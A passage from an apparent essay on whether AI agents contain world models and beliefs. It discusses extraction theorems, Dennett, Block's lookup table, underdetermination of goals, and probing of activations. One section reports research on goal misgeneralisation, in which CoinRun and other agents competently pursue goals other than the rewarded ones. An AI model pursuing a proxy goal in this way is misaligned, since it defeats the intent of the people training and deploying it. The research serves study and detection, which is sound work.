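The first action commits the agent to one alternative. The agent can always return to the door for another push, so the number of openings follows a binomial distribution and the agent's best chance of success depends only on P. If P is 0.7, the probability of at most six openings is 0.35, and the probability of at most seven is 0.62. An optimal agent therefore starts with b for every k up to six, and with a from seven onwards. The switch at seven out of ten gives an estimate of 0.7 for P.

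A less reliable agent might switch too early or too late, but not by much, because a larger error would mean choosing an alternative far less likely to succeed. Even with a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch only at six, seven or eight.

Each push adds two simple goals to the sequence, one for getting to the door and pushing it and one for the result. With the first action, ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. If P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

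|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a failure rate of 0.1 and a P of 0.5, the error is at most about 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.053 at depth 201. A much worse agent can give the same bound if it can pursue longer goals. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best one, but at depth 1,801 the error is at most 0.053.

The estimate can miss rare events entirely. If P is 0.02, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.030, which is larger than P, so the estimate may be zero. This can happen even with a perfect agent, because depth 51 allows only 25 pushes and the probability that the door never opens in 25 pushes is 0.60. The agent therefore chooses "at most zero openings", as it would if the door could never open. Depth 201 allows 100 pushes, and a perfect agent then switches at two openings, so we can tell that the door sometimes opens. Richens and colleagues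 conclude that agents with limited goals or imperfect performance may need to learn only the more common transitions.

The transition probabilities also leave out some causal facts. Suppose the door's colour and a light above it always change together. An agent can pursue any goal in this environment without knowing which affects the other, but it would need to know this if someone repainted the door. Richens and colleagues infer that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

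Nayebi adds that even exact transition probabilities do not determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. For example, a hidden coin toss alone might decide whether a light comes on in one environment, while in another, pressing a button might reverse the effect of the toss. The light has a one-half chance of coming on in both environments, whether or not the agent presses the button, but pressing it changes the outcome only in the second.

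### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also prove that agents with only immediate goals need no such model. An agent that is optimal for every goal it must achieve with its next step only has to know which action is most likely to succeed. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. Any set of choices is therefore compatible with any value of P from 0 to 1, and no algorithm can use the choices to narrow that range.

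The corridor agent is in this position if a single choice of direction ends the episode. Going right when the green door is visible is the best choice whether food lies there 96% or 60% of the time. Even if the agent has to take several steps, the main theorem does not apply, because the agent has learned to pursue only one goal. H may represent something about the corridor, but the agent's competence does not prove that it has a transition model.

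### Agents that fail at some goals

The main theorem requires a failure rate below 1 on every goal of a given depth. A real agent might be nearly perfect at most of these goals but fail completely at a few, and even one such goal makes the bound useless.

Richens and colleagues tested how well their approach works for such agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and then applied a simplified version of their algorithm. Although every agent failed completely at some goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities was modest. For goals of depth 50, it fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most.

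All of these agents were model-based, meaning that each learned a transition model from its experience and used it to choose its actions. The algorithm had access only to those choices. The experiment therefore shows that one can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, even if the agent is far from perfect. It does not test whether agents without an explicit model develop an implicit one.

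Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that the worst-case requirement is generally too strong. If a suboptimal agent's choices depend only on its goal and the current state, then no failure rate below 1 holds for goals of every depth, because small shortcomings compound over long sequences. An agent that is 99% as likely as the best agent to complete a step is only about 37% as likely to complete it 100 times in a row.

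Lu and colleagues therefore test, one transition at a time, whether the agent does well on goals that depend only on that transition. Their procedure guarantees an accurate estimate of the transition's probability only if the agent passes. In a maze with 625 positions, they placed a key and a door at transitions where the agent had passed, and a pen and paper at transitions where it had not. The agent consistently fetched the key and unlocked the door, but it often went round in circles when it had to write on the paper. Researchers need the true probabilities, or good estimates of them, to determine whether the agent passes. They can therefore use the procedure to check what an agent has learned about a familiar environment, but not to learn about an unfamiliar one.

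Nayebi instead requires only low average regret over the test goals, so an agent can fail some of them completely. The guarantee then also holds only on average, so the estimates for particular transitions may be far off.

### Randomness and partial observability

Many real agents choose some of their actions at random, and few see the full state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, with some conditions.

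For agents that act randomly, the failure rate must be below one half. An agent could toss a coin to choose between actions a and b and then do its best. It would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, whatever the value of P, and its choices would reveal nothing. With m attempts at the transition, which take a goal of depth 2m + 1, the new bound is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

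This bound is looser than the original. With a failure rate of 0.1 and a P of 0.5, the error is at most about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.08 at depth 201.

The same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the environment, provided that its goals refer to the environment's true states and that it is not penalized for taking a long time. The environment must still be finite, and every state must be reachable from every other. Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive, since it applies even if all states look the same to the agent. In such an environment, the best policy is to choose between a and b, which is the only step where knowing P helps, and then move at random. The agent will eventually have pushed the door ten times, although it cannot tell when.

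The theorem would not hold if the goals referred to the agent's observations instead. An agent for which everything looks the same could achieve every achievable goal of this kind without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes also suspects that the result may fail if the agent is penalized for delay, since moving at random might then no longer be optimal.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents in fully observed environments. The agent only has to choose between, say, having the door open three times in a row and having it stay shut five times in a row. If its failure rate is below one half, varying these two numbers gives an estimate whose error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

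### From the policy to the agent's internal states

Richens and colleagues write that their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model in any particular way, such as for planning. Levine similarly notes that the 2024 theorem does not establish how, or even whether, the agent represents the model.

The difficulty is that the extraction algorithm itself combines the information needed to estimate P. For an estimate based on 25 pushes, it may have to give the agent 26 goals, one for each k from 0 to 25, and record the first action each time. Each action indicates only which of two outcomes is likelier. Imagine 26 clerks in separate rooms. One knows whether the door is likely to open more than three times in 25 pushes, another whether it is likely to open more than four times, and so on. An auditor who questioned all of them could work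 out the probability that the door opens, even though none of the clerks knows it.

An agent could be like the clerks. Suppose its designers calculate the best first action for every test goal and store the results in a table, along with directions for getting from each state to every other. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, so with 26 goals for each, the table holds 52,000 first actions. The algorithm would recover an accurate transition model from this agent. But the agent reads only one first action for each goal, and nothing it reads gives a transition's probability.

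In the corridor table described earlier, by contrast, each entry stands for one transition, so correcting an entry corrects every plan that depends on it. If the door became easier or harder to open, the table of first actions could need separate corrections for many goals. Both agents carry information about transitions, but only the planner uses a state that stands for a single transition.

Richens and colleagues argue that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model because the activations determine the policy. This is true of the activations for all goals taken together. When the agent has a single goal, its activations need to determine only its actions for that goal, and the rest of the information can stay in the weights. Researchers who look for a transition probability in the activations during an ordinary episode might therefore find nothing, which would not contradict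 the theorem.

The theorem thus shows that the agent carries information about its environment, which is the first of the three requirements Harding identified, but not that the agent uses this information, which is the second. The extraction algorithm is not part of the agent, so its success does not even show that the information is usable in Baker and colleagues' sense, meaning that other parts of the agent could easily read it. Changing an internal state and observing the effect on behaviour would test more directly whether the agent uses the information, although Richens and colleagues worry that such evidence risks circularity.

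The proof also assumes that we know what the agent's goals are about. Suppose an agent takes goals as input, and throughout its training food was behind green doors and nowhere else. A goal input that its designers read as "get to the food" would fit "get to the green door" just as well. Researchers cannot use the theorem to choose between these interpretations, because they have to interpret the goal inputs before they can apply it.

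One reply is that no real agent could be a giant table. Cifuentes points out that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially, so storing a separate response for each soon becomes impossible. An agent of limited size that succeeds at most of these goals must reuse something from one goal to the next, and transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. Reuse of transition probabilities may well be the best explanation of a very general agent's success, but that explanation depends on further assumptions about the agent's size and what training tends to produce. The proof needs only a short list of goals for each transition, and a table could store the responses to those.

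### What an agent's memory must distinguish

A better reply comes from Nayebi's theorem about memory, which applies to agents that see only part of their environment. Suppose the corridor agent can see whether there is a green door only at the start. Later, when the view is the same in every episode, researchers ask it to bet on whether food lies to the right. The probability that it does is 0.96 if there was a door and 0.04 if there was not. An agent whose memory is in the same state in both cases has to bet the same way in both. If the two cases are equally common, it wins half its bets, while the best possible agent wins 96%.

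In general, let the probability of the event be at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after another. If an agent's memory does not distinguish the two histories, its average regret on such bets, as a fraction of the best possible success rate, is at least

½ × 4γ/(1 + 2γ)

In the corridor, γ is 0.46, and an agent with the same memory state for both histories has a regret of at least about 0.48. An agent with lower regret must therefore have different memory states for the two histories. If an agent's memory merges only some of the histories it should distinguish, the minimum regret is proportionally lower.

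This theorem is about the agent's own states, which affect what the agent does. In Nayebi's setup, the agent's memory depends only on what has happened so far, and the bet is a separate input. The same memory state must therefore work for any bet that might come next, whereas each clerk had to answer only one question.

The memory might still contain no transition model. It has to record what varies from one episode to the next, such as whether there was a door. The connection between doors and food stays the same, so it can be stored in the weights, or even in a table that lists a bet for every combination of memory state and question. The theorem therefore gives more direct support for a state representation than for a transition model. It also does not determine the content of the memory state, because "there was a door", "food is to the right" and "bet on food" would all distinguish the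 two histories equally well.

Simple bets also reveal little about probabilities, because an agent should bet on food whether the probability of food is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi proves that researchers can recover the probabilities by having the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, the typical error for a perfect agent is at most 0.05. The agent's choices are therefore sensitive to the probability, but the agent could again store a separate response for each lottery.

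### Recovering the agent's own model

The main theorem measures an agent's competence by its success in the actual environment, so it may not apply to an agent that fails because it is wrong about the environment. Richens and colleagues describe a variant for such agents, which assumes that the policy is close to optimal under the agent's own model of the environment, whether or not that model is accurate. The same algorithm then recovers the agent's model, with the same error bound. This variant requires less of the agent than Savage's theorem, which derives beliefs and preferences from strict axioms of rationality.

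Suppose the door opened nine times in ten during training but has since stiffened and now opens only half the time. An agent with frozen weights continues to choose as it did before, so the algorithm still returns an estimate of about 0.9. That estimate accurately describes the agent's model, but not how the door now behaves. A similar mismatch between model and environment may explain why, in the experiment with 20 states, the average error for the most experienced agents fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.032 at depth 100, but only to 0.031 at depth 600. By then, the algorithm was presumably recovering the agents' models almost exactly, including their mistakes.

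The variant allows an agent to be wrong, as an account of representation should. But it assumes that the agent has a model, which the main theorem was supposed to prove. It also assumes that the agent acts consistently on this model, and behaviour may not reveal whether it does. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly at every goal in some set, there is a false model of the environment in which the same policy would count as competent. The agent with the stiff door behaves as if it believed that the door opens nine times in ten. It might instead have the right probability and make planning mistakes, so Lu and colleagues make no claim about transitions that fail their test.

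## What behaviour can and cannot reveal

Some philosophers think that the difference between a false belief and a planning mistake is real only if it would show somewhere in the agent's behaviour. Others think that beliefs are states inside the agent and that behaviour is only evidence for them. On either view, researchers face a practical problem because they see an agent in only some of the situations it could meet.

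### Belief as predictability

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. A cook who leaves a pot on the burner relies on physics. Someone who sets an alarm clock assumes that it will work as designed, whatever is inside it. With people, we usually work out what they ought to want and what they ought to believe given what they have been exposed to, then expect them to act rationally on both. Dennett calls this third way the intentional strategy. On his view, anything for which the strategy yields many reliable predictions is a believer in the full sense, and its beliefs are those assigned by the most predictive interpretation.

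Dennett does not count something as a believer just because its behaviour fits some set of beliefs and desires. A lectern stays where it is, as it would if it wanted to be at the centre of the civilised world and believed it was already there. But we already knew it would stay put, so interpreting it this way adds no predictive power. Interpreting a chess computer as a player that wants to win adds a great deal, because only a few of the many legal moves make sense for such a player.

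Dennett also denies that beliefs are only a matter of the observer's interpretation. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords from physics alone. They would still miss that countless other movements would also have counted as ordering 500 shares of General Motors, with the same effect on the market. We can choose whether to use the intentional strategy, but whether it works is an objective fact.

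A thermostat has beliefs only in a very thin sense. Its control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other devices, so nothing about the mechanism itself makes its states about heat. Dennett imagines giving the thermostat an eye that recognises shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to find another setting in which the device would work, so fewer interpretations of its states fit. In a complex enough system, only one interpretation may remain in practice, though others are always possible in principle. Dennett accepts that two interpretations may sometimes be about equally good, with no further fact to decide between them.

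The corridor agent is much closer to the simple thermostat. The same network would do just as well if the reward were water, or if its camera watched a conveyor belt on which green boxes had to go right. On Dennett's view, there may be no fact about whether it believes that food is to the right or that a door is, because its behaviour is too limited to determine the answer.

A computer can learn to make predictions of this general kind. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained an observer network to watch an agent's past episodes in small grid worlds and predict what it would do in a new one. The observer had no access to the agent's parameters or rewards. It learned to infer agents' goals and to anticipate what they would do when they were wrong about where things were. However, the researchers had also trained those agents to estimate the locations of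 objects, so there was independent reason to think that the agents had estimates that could be false. The observer also learned to predict agents that had no beliefs or desires and picked moves from a fixed list of probabilities, about as well as is theoretically possible. Predictability alone is therefore not enough for belief, even by Dennett's standard, which requires that the prediction work because it attributes beliefs and desires.

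### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that even perfect behaviour would not guarantee intelligence. In principle, programmers could list every typed conversation that fits into an hour and in which at least one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by working out what one particular person would say. The list would be enormous but finite, and a machine could store it. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the person replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and so on. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers came up with every reply in advance.

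Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He excludes one kind of process but does not require any particular alternative, so Martians whose brains worked quite differently from ours could still be intelligent. A machine that could learn and solve problems would also have its own intelligence, rather than merely displaying that of its programmers. Block compares the lookup machine to Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

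*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. The machine has nothing stored for the sixty-first minute. A person's ability to converse has no such limit, so a behaviourist could say that the machine only seems to have the same ability. But the programmers could in principle build a machine to pass a test of any given length, so no test of fixed length could expose every machine of this kind.

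Block extends the argument to robots. If a robot's sensors distinguish only finitely many inputs, a list of responses could cover everything it might see or hear in its lifetime. The agent with a table of 52,000 first actions was a small version of this robot.

Most researchers who look for representations inside agents share Block's assumption that inner processes matter. Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, describes two approaches to AI agency. For an instrumentalist, representing a goal means showing a certain pattern of behaviour. A realist looks for internal representations that the system uses to calculate what to do. Shea uses "outcome-directed" for behaviour that reliably produces an outcome, and reserves "goal-directed" for behaviour produced by such representations. By this distinction, the lookup robot could be outcome-directed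 without being goal-directed.

Shea points out that realists need to say something about coherence, though this paper does not argue for realism. An instrumentalist can attribute goals only if the behaviour forms a fairly coherent pattern. Internal representations, however, need not cohere, and a system with several of them can undermine with one action what it has just achieved with another. A person at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep the respect of friends has to weigh these goals in a fairly stable way. For Shea, having mechanisms that weigh goals in this way is part of what makes a system an agent.

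### Different beliefs and goals behind the same choices

Block recounts an argument from Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will take one only if they recognise it as ice cream and have no stronger reason to refuse. A desire therefore leads to an action only in combination with other mental states, and different combinations can lead to the same action. An agent may go right because it wants food and expects it there, or because it wants to avoid food and expects it on the left. Its behaviour fits both hypotheses, a problem called underdetermination.

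In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that seems to solve the problem. It concerns an agent choosing between acts whose results depend on facts the agent is unsure of. If the agent's choices satisfy certain axioms, then exactly one set of probabilities and, apart from the choice of scale, one set of utilities describe it as always maximising expected utility. One of these axioms is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

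The result is unique only if we assume that an outcome is worth the same whatever else is true. Suppose one agent believes food is on the right with probability 0.6 and on the left with probability 0.4, and values food at 1 in either place. Another thinks both sides are equally likely but values food at 1.2 on the right and 0.8 on the left. Going right is worth 0.6 to both agents, and going left 0.4. They would agree about every bet whose prize is food, although their beliefs differ.

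Savage's axioms also require only that the agent's choices be consistent with one another. If a network with random weights happened to choose consistently, the theorem would assign it probabilities before it had learned anything. An agent that consistently bet on food at the wrong end of the corridor would count as believing that the food was there. Savage's theorem thus fits a model to an agent's choices without showing that the agent has learned about the world. The theorems about competent agents can show more about what the agent has learned because they assume that it succeeds in its actual environment.

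Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, faces the same problem, because different reward functions can fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since no policy could do better. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) discusses two sources of ambiguity that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh distinguished. Some changes to a reward function, such as doubling every reward, never affect which policy is better, so no behaviour could reveal them. In other cases, two reward functions favour the same behaviour in every situation anyone has observed but different behaviour elsewhere. Testing the agent in new situations can reduce only this second kind of ambiguity.

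### Two models of the same patients

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows precisely how much behaviour in one environment reveals about behaviour in another, for agents whose choices follow from a causal model. Such a model has a rule for each variable that computes its value from other variables and from unobserved factors. The agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to its model. Bellot and colleagues require only that the model track the agent's behaviour and make no claim about what is physically inside the agent, so its "beliefs" here are close to beliefs in Dennett's sense.

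They call an agent grounded in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for what would follow each decision there. Assuming this may be reasonable for an agent trained there by reinforcement learning. They also assume that the observer has seen the results of every decision and knows what the agent is trying to maximise. The agent is weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision because some alternative is better in every model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. When there are only two options, weak and strong predictability are equivalent.

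In their main example, an AI system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, Z, which is either 0 or 1, and on an unobserved factor that divides patients into five equally common types. The system has learned exactly how often patients recover with each treatment. Its designers now want to use it for people who take another drug that fixes Z at 1. The table gives two models the system might have.

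| Patient type | Z without the drug | Recovers in training with treatment 0 / 1 | Model A, Z fixed at 1 | Model B, Z fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No / yes | No / yes | No / yes |
| 2 | 0 | No / yes | No / no | Yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | Yes / no | No / yes | Yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | Yes / yes | Yes / yes | Yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | No / no | No / yes | Yes / no |
| Share of all patients | 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

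The two models make the same predictions in training, where treatment 1 is the better choice under both. With Z fixed at 1, Model A predicts a recovery rate of 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 0, so a system with this model would still choose treatment 1. Model B predicts 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.8 for treatment 0, so a system with that model would switch to treatment 0. Someone who had seen only the training data could not tell which system they had.

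Other models also fit the data, but not every recovery rate is possible. Types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients, have Z at 1 anyway, so the drug makes no difference to them. All of them recover with treatment 1, and half of them, or 20% of all patients, recover with treatment 0. The data contain no information about how the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure changed. With Z fixed at 1, the system might therefore expect treatment 1 to work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients, and treatment 0 for 20% to 80%.

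In the worst case for treatment 1, its advantage over treatment 0 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, its advantage over treatment 1 is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The observer could rule out one treatment only if the other had an advantage above zero even in its worst case. Neither does, so the system might choose either.

The observer could rule out a treatment if the new situation had been common in training. Suppose 90% of patients had Z at 1 without the drug, and treatment 1 cured all of them while treatment 0 cured half. Treatment 1 would then work for at least 90% of patients when Z is fixed, and treatment 0 for at most 45% + 10% = 55%. A grounded system would have to choose treatment 1.

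A system is also easier to predict if it is grounded in several environments, since each environment rules out some models. Knowing the causal structure can help too, for example knowing that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery once some third variable is taken into account. Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the system's probabilities can be off by up to 0.1 in total, the worst cases fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If it pursues a stand-in for recovery that is present in at least 90% of patients who recover, the worst cases are −0.64 and −0.82. If the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, without learning what, both worst cases are −1, and an observer can learn nothing about its choice from its behaviour in training.

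Bellot and colleagues apply the same method to an agent's beliefs about fairness and harm. By their definition, an agent believes a decision is fair if it expects that the people affected would have done equally well as members of another group. If the actual expected utility for one group is 0.7, the agent might believe that belonging to the other group would have changed it by anything from −0.7 to +0.3. This range always includes zero, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that the agent believes its decisions are unfair. The range is also always one unit wide, the full width of the utility scale, so the observer can't conclude from behaviour that the agent believes they are close to fair either.

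Perceived harm is somewhat easier to bound. Bellot and colleagues define it as how much better off people would have been under a default decision, according to the agent's model. The overall recovery rates of 0.4 and 0.6 are consistent with treatment 1 harming nobody compared with treatment 0, or harming all of the 40% of patients who would have recovered with treatment 0. In both models in the table, treatment 1 harms 20% of patients, because only type 3 does worse with it.

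### CoinRun and goal misgeneralisation

Researchers can separate some of these possibilities by putting an agent in an environment where those possibilities lead to different choices. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The player starts at the far left of each level and earns a reward only by getting past obstacles and collecting a coin at the far right. An agent that always reaches the coin might be pursuing the coin, the right-hand end of the level or the wall there.

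Langosco and colleagues trained agents on this game and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. The researchers then made the end wall permeable to distinguish "go right" from "go to the wall". The agent reached the wall 114 times, and went through and kept going right each time.

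| Candidate goal | When the coin is elsewhere | When the wall is permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin, wherever it is | Excluded, because the agent passes it by | Not needed |
| Get to the wall | Fits | Excluded, because the agent goes through |
| Go right | Fits | Fits |
| Get the coin, which the agent takes to be as far right as possible | Fits | Fits |

The last candidate combines the intended goal with a false belief. Langosco and colleagues allow that an agent might fail to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. The experiments do not rule out that the agent wants coins but is mistaken about where they are, although "go right" is simpler and a reasonable description of what the agent does.

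The agents also had a critic, whose value estimates were highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be. The coin itself had no discernible effect on these estimates. The critic thus appears to assign value to reaching the wall, while the policy takes the agent past it. Shea says a realist must allow for this kind of incoherence. Someone who watched the agent play would have noticed only the policy's preference. Langosco and colleagues found the critic's by reading its output directly.

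Counting how often the agent collected the coin would have wrongly suggested partial success. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment, their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, but a simple program that only ever moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often on the way. The small difference may be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it, so the coin may have had a slight influence.

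Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked for the company Aligned AI, also used a proprietary algorithm to look for reward functions that would explain the training data. It found two, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person then had to choose between them, because the original levels favoured neither.

More varied training removes much of the ambiguity. In the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, agents pursued the coin far more consistently when just 2% of training levels placed it at random. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere. Such levels do not always help, because an agent that fails all of them loses at most 1% of its expected reward if they make up 1% of training, and training may not correct the failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization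 via Minimax Regret* (2025) finds that agents trained on randomly varied grid worlds still misgeneralise. Methods that concentrate on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result were more robust, though not perfect.

Other environments separate other candidate goals. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which counts against "line" as the goal and leaves "yellow thing" as a possibility. In another game, agents earned rewards by opening chests with keys, and chests outnumbered keys two to one. When keys outnumbered chests instead, the agents collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Some even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys they were carrying.

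Failures can also be uninformative. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a short decision tree that people can read. In training, the goal and some lava were always in the same places, with the goal in the top right corner. The tree showed that the agent had learned a route for this one layout, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. This failure rules out "reach the goal wherever it is" but doesn't support any other goal, such as reaching the corner.

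Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to tell these failures apart, by comparing how probable an agent's path is if it is pursuing some reward with how probable it is if the agent is a "device" following an arbitrary rule. In a grid world, their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's former location came from a goal-directed agent, but only 0.07 for a path from a policy that had memorised its moves. As in Dennett's treatment of the lectern, attributing a goal has to improve the prediction. The method does not answer Block's objection, because a lookup table that produced the same path would get the same score.

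### A test for the corridor agent

A similar experiment could narrow down the goals and beliefs of the corridor agent. Suppose that in training the green door always stood at the right-hand end. Researchers could freeze the agent's weights and run 100 episodes with each of these changes:

- **A green door at the left-hand end.** An agent that approaches doors should go left, and one that treats green as a signal to turn right should still go right.
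- **A green curtain at one end and a red door at the other.** As with the gem and the line, the agent has to choose between colour and kind of object.
- **A green door on the right and food in plain view on the left.** An agent that wants food and can recognise it should go left.

Even a clear result could have more than one explanation. If the agent approaches the green curtain, it may be looking for green things, or it may be looking for doors and have mistaken the curtain for one. If the agent were more versatile, researchers could check whether it treats the curtain as a door in other ways, for instance whether it tries to push the curtain open. The corridor agent can only move left or right, so it has no other behaviour to check.

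Suppose that after many more tests, researchers know exactly what the agent would do in every possible scene, and that it goes right whenever it sees anything green. On Millikan's account, its state would still be about food, and on Neander's, it would still be about green. Both accounts are compatible with everything the agent would ever do. More tests can reduce uncertainty about an agent's behaviour, but they cannot settle the part of the indeterminacy of content that comes from disagreement about what content is.

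### Fitting a model to many choices

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured agents' preferences across many objects instead of testing a few candidate goals. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring in mazes. Twelve agents were trained on one goal, and the other 96 on two goals, one after the other. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair.

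The agents were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score, as in chess ratings, so that the probability of choosing one object over another depends on the difference between their scores. A difference of 1 means the agent chooses the higher-scoring object with a probability of 73%. Scores fitted to some of an agent's choices correctly predicted its preference in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, although training had not required the agent to rank objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the reverse with the yellow gem, so results about one kind of agent may not carry over to another.

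Agents also continued to favour features of their first goal after training on a second, even when the two goals had nothing in common. Two agents can therefore perform the same task equally well but behave differently in other situations because of what they learned before. Each agent was trained only once, with one type of network and one learning algorithm.

Brown and Young then built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It simulates how training would change ten variables, one for each colour or shape, whereas the agents' networks have 4.8 million parameters. When fitted only to agents with a single goal, the model also predicted the preferences of agents with two, and did better than a version that ignored the first goal.

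A model can fit behaviour well while leaving out something that affects it. A version of this model that ignored the order of the two goals fitted the data almost as well, even though Brown and Young found that reversing the order could change an agent's preferences significantly. The model's fit therefore does not by itself show that the networks contain something like these ten variables.

Researchers who study cognition in animals, plants and bacteria have the same difficulty. Gamboa (2023), in *On Cognitive Modeling and Other Minds*, discusses attempts to settle whether such organisms think, using mathematical models fitted to their behaviour. Some models only summarise behaviour, while process models are meant to describe the steps that produce it, and it is hard to tell the two kinds apart. Gamboa argues that even when a process model fits well, the fit alone is not strong evidence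 for any cognitive process, let alone one shared with humans.

For example, a model with value estimates might closely match how the corridor agent gradually came to go right more often, but an agent whose training adjusted its policy directly, without value estimates, could improve in the same way. Similarly, some agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban do better when they get extra time before their first move. A planner would also do better with extra time, but other processes could benefit from more computation too.

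## Reading features off an agent's activations

An agent that does better with extra time may be planning. Researchers can look for a plan in its activations instead of inferring one from its moves. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen feature of the situation from those activations. Researchers have used probes to look for planned moves in Sokoban agents, maps in agents that navigate houses, and chess concepts in AlphaZero.

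### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether the corridor agent's unit H carries information about food. They run the agent without changing its weights and record, in each episode, H's activity and whether food lay to the right. They train the probe on some of these records and test it on the rest, so it cannot score well just by memorising.

A probe on H correctly predicts whether there is a green door in 100% of episodes and whether there is food to the right in 96%. In 1,000 episodes, it is wrong about food 40 times: 20 when there is a door but no food, and 20 when there is food but no door. We can't tell from either score whether H represents the door or the food.

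Guessing would be right half the time here. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) correct for this by rescaling accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. On this scale the door probe scores 1 and the food probe 0.92. For features that come in degrees, such as how good a chess position is, they use r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average.

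A probe can also output a probability for each label, and Harding uses these probabilities to connect probing with information. The probe's average loss is low when it gives the correct label a high probability. Subtracting this loss from the initial uncertainty about the label gives a lower limit on the information the activations contain about it. For food, the best probe on H reaches the 0.76 bits calculated earlier. In a larger network, the true figure could be higher than the limit because someone might find a better probe, so a probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is missing.

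### Controls

A probe may score well because the feature is already easy to read from the observation, regardless of what the agent has learned. In AlphaZero, for example, a probe can predict each player's piece count from any layer, but also from the board that the network receives as input. A network cannot add information about the board beyond what its input contains, but it can make that information easier to read. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with an encrypted image, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder to understand.

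Researchers therefore compare a probe trained on the activations with one trained on the raw observation. This comparison tests whether a world model is "learned" in the sense of Li and colleagues. Researchers can also train a probe on the observation and activations together and measure how much the activations add beyond the observation alone. *Conditional probing* (2021) develops this approach for language models.

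Probes can also score well on untrained networks. AlphaZero's input consists of 7,616 numbers, while each of its main layers has 16,384 activations. Even with random weights, a layer gives the probe more numbers to combine than the input does, and some combination may happen to fit. Training the same kind of probe on an untrained network shows how much of the score comes from this.

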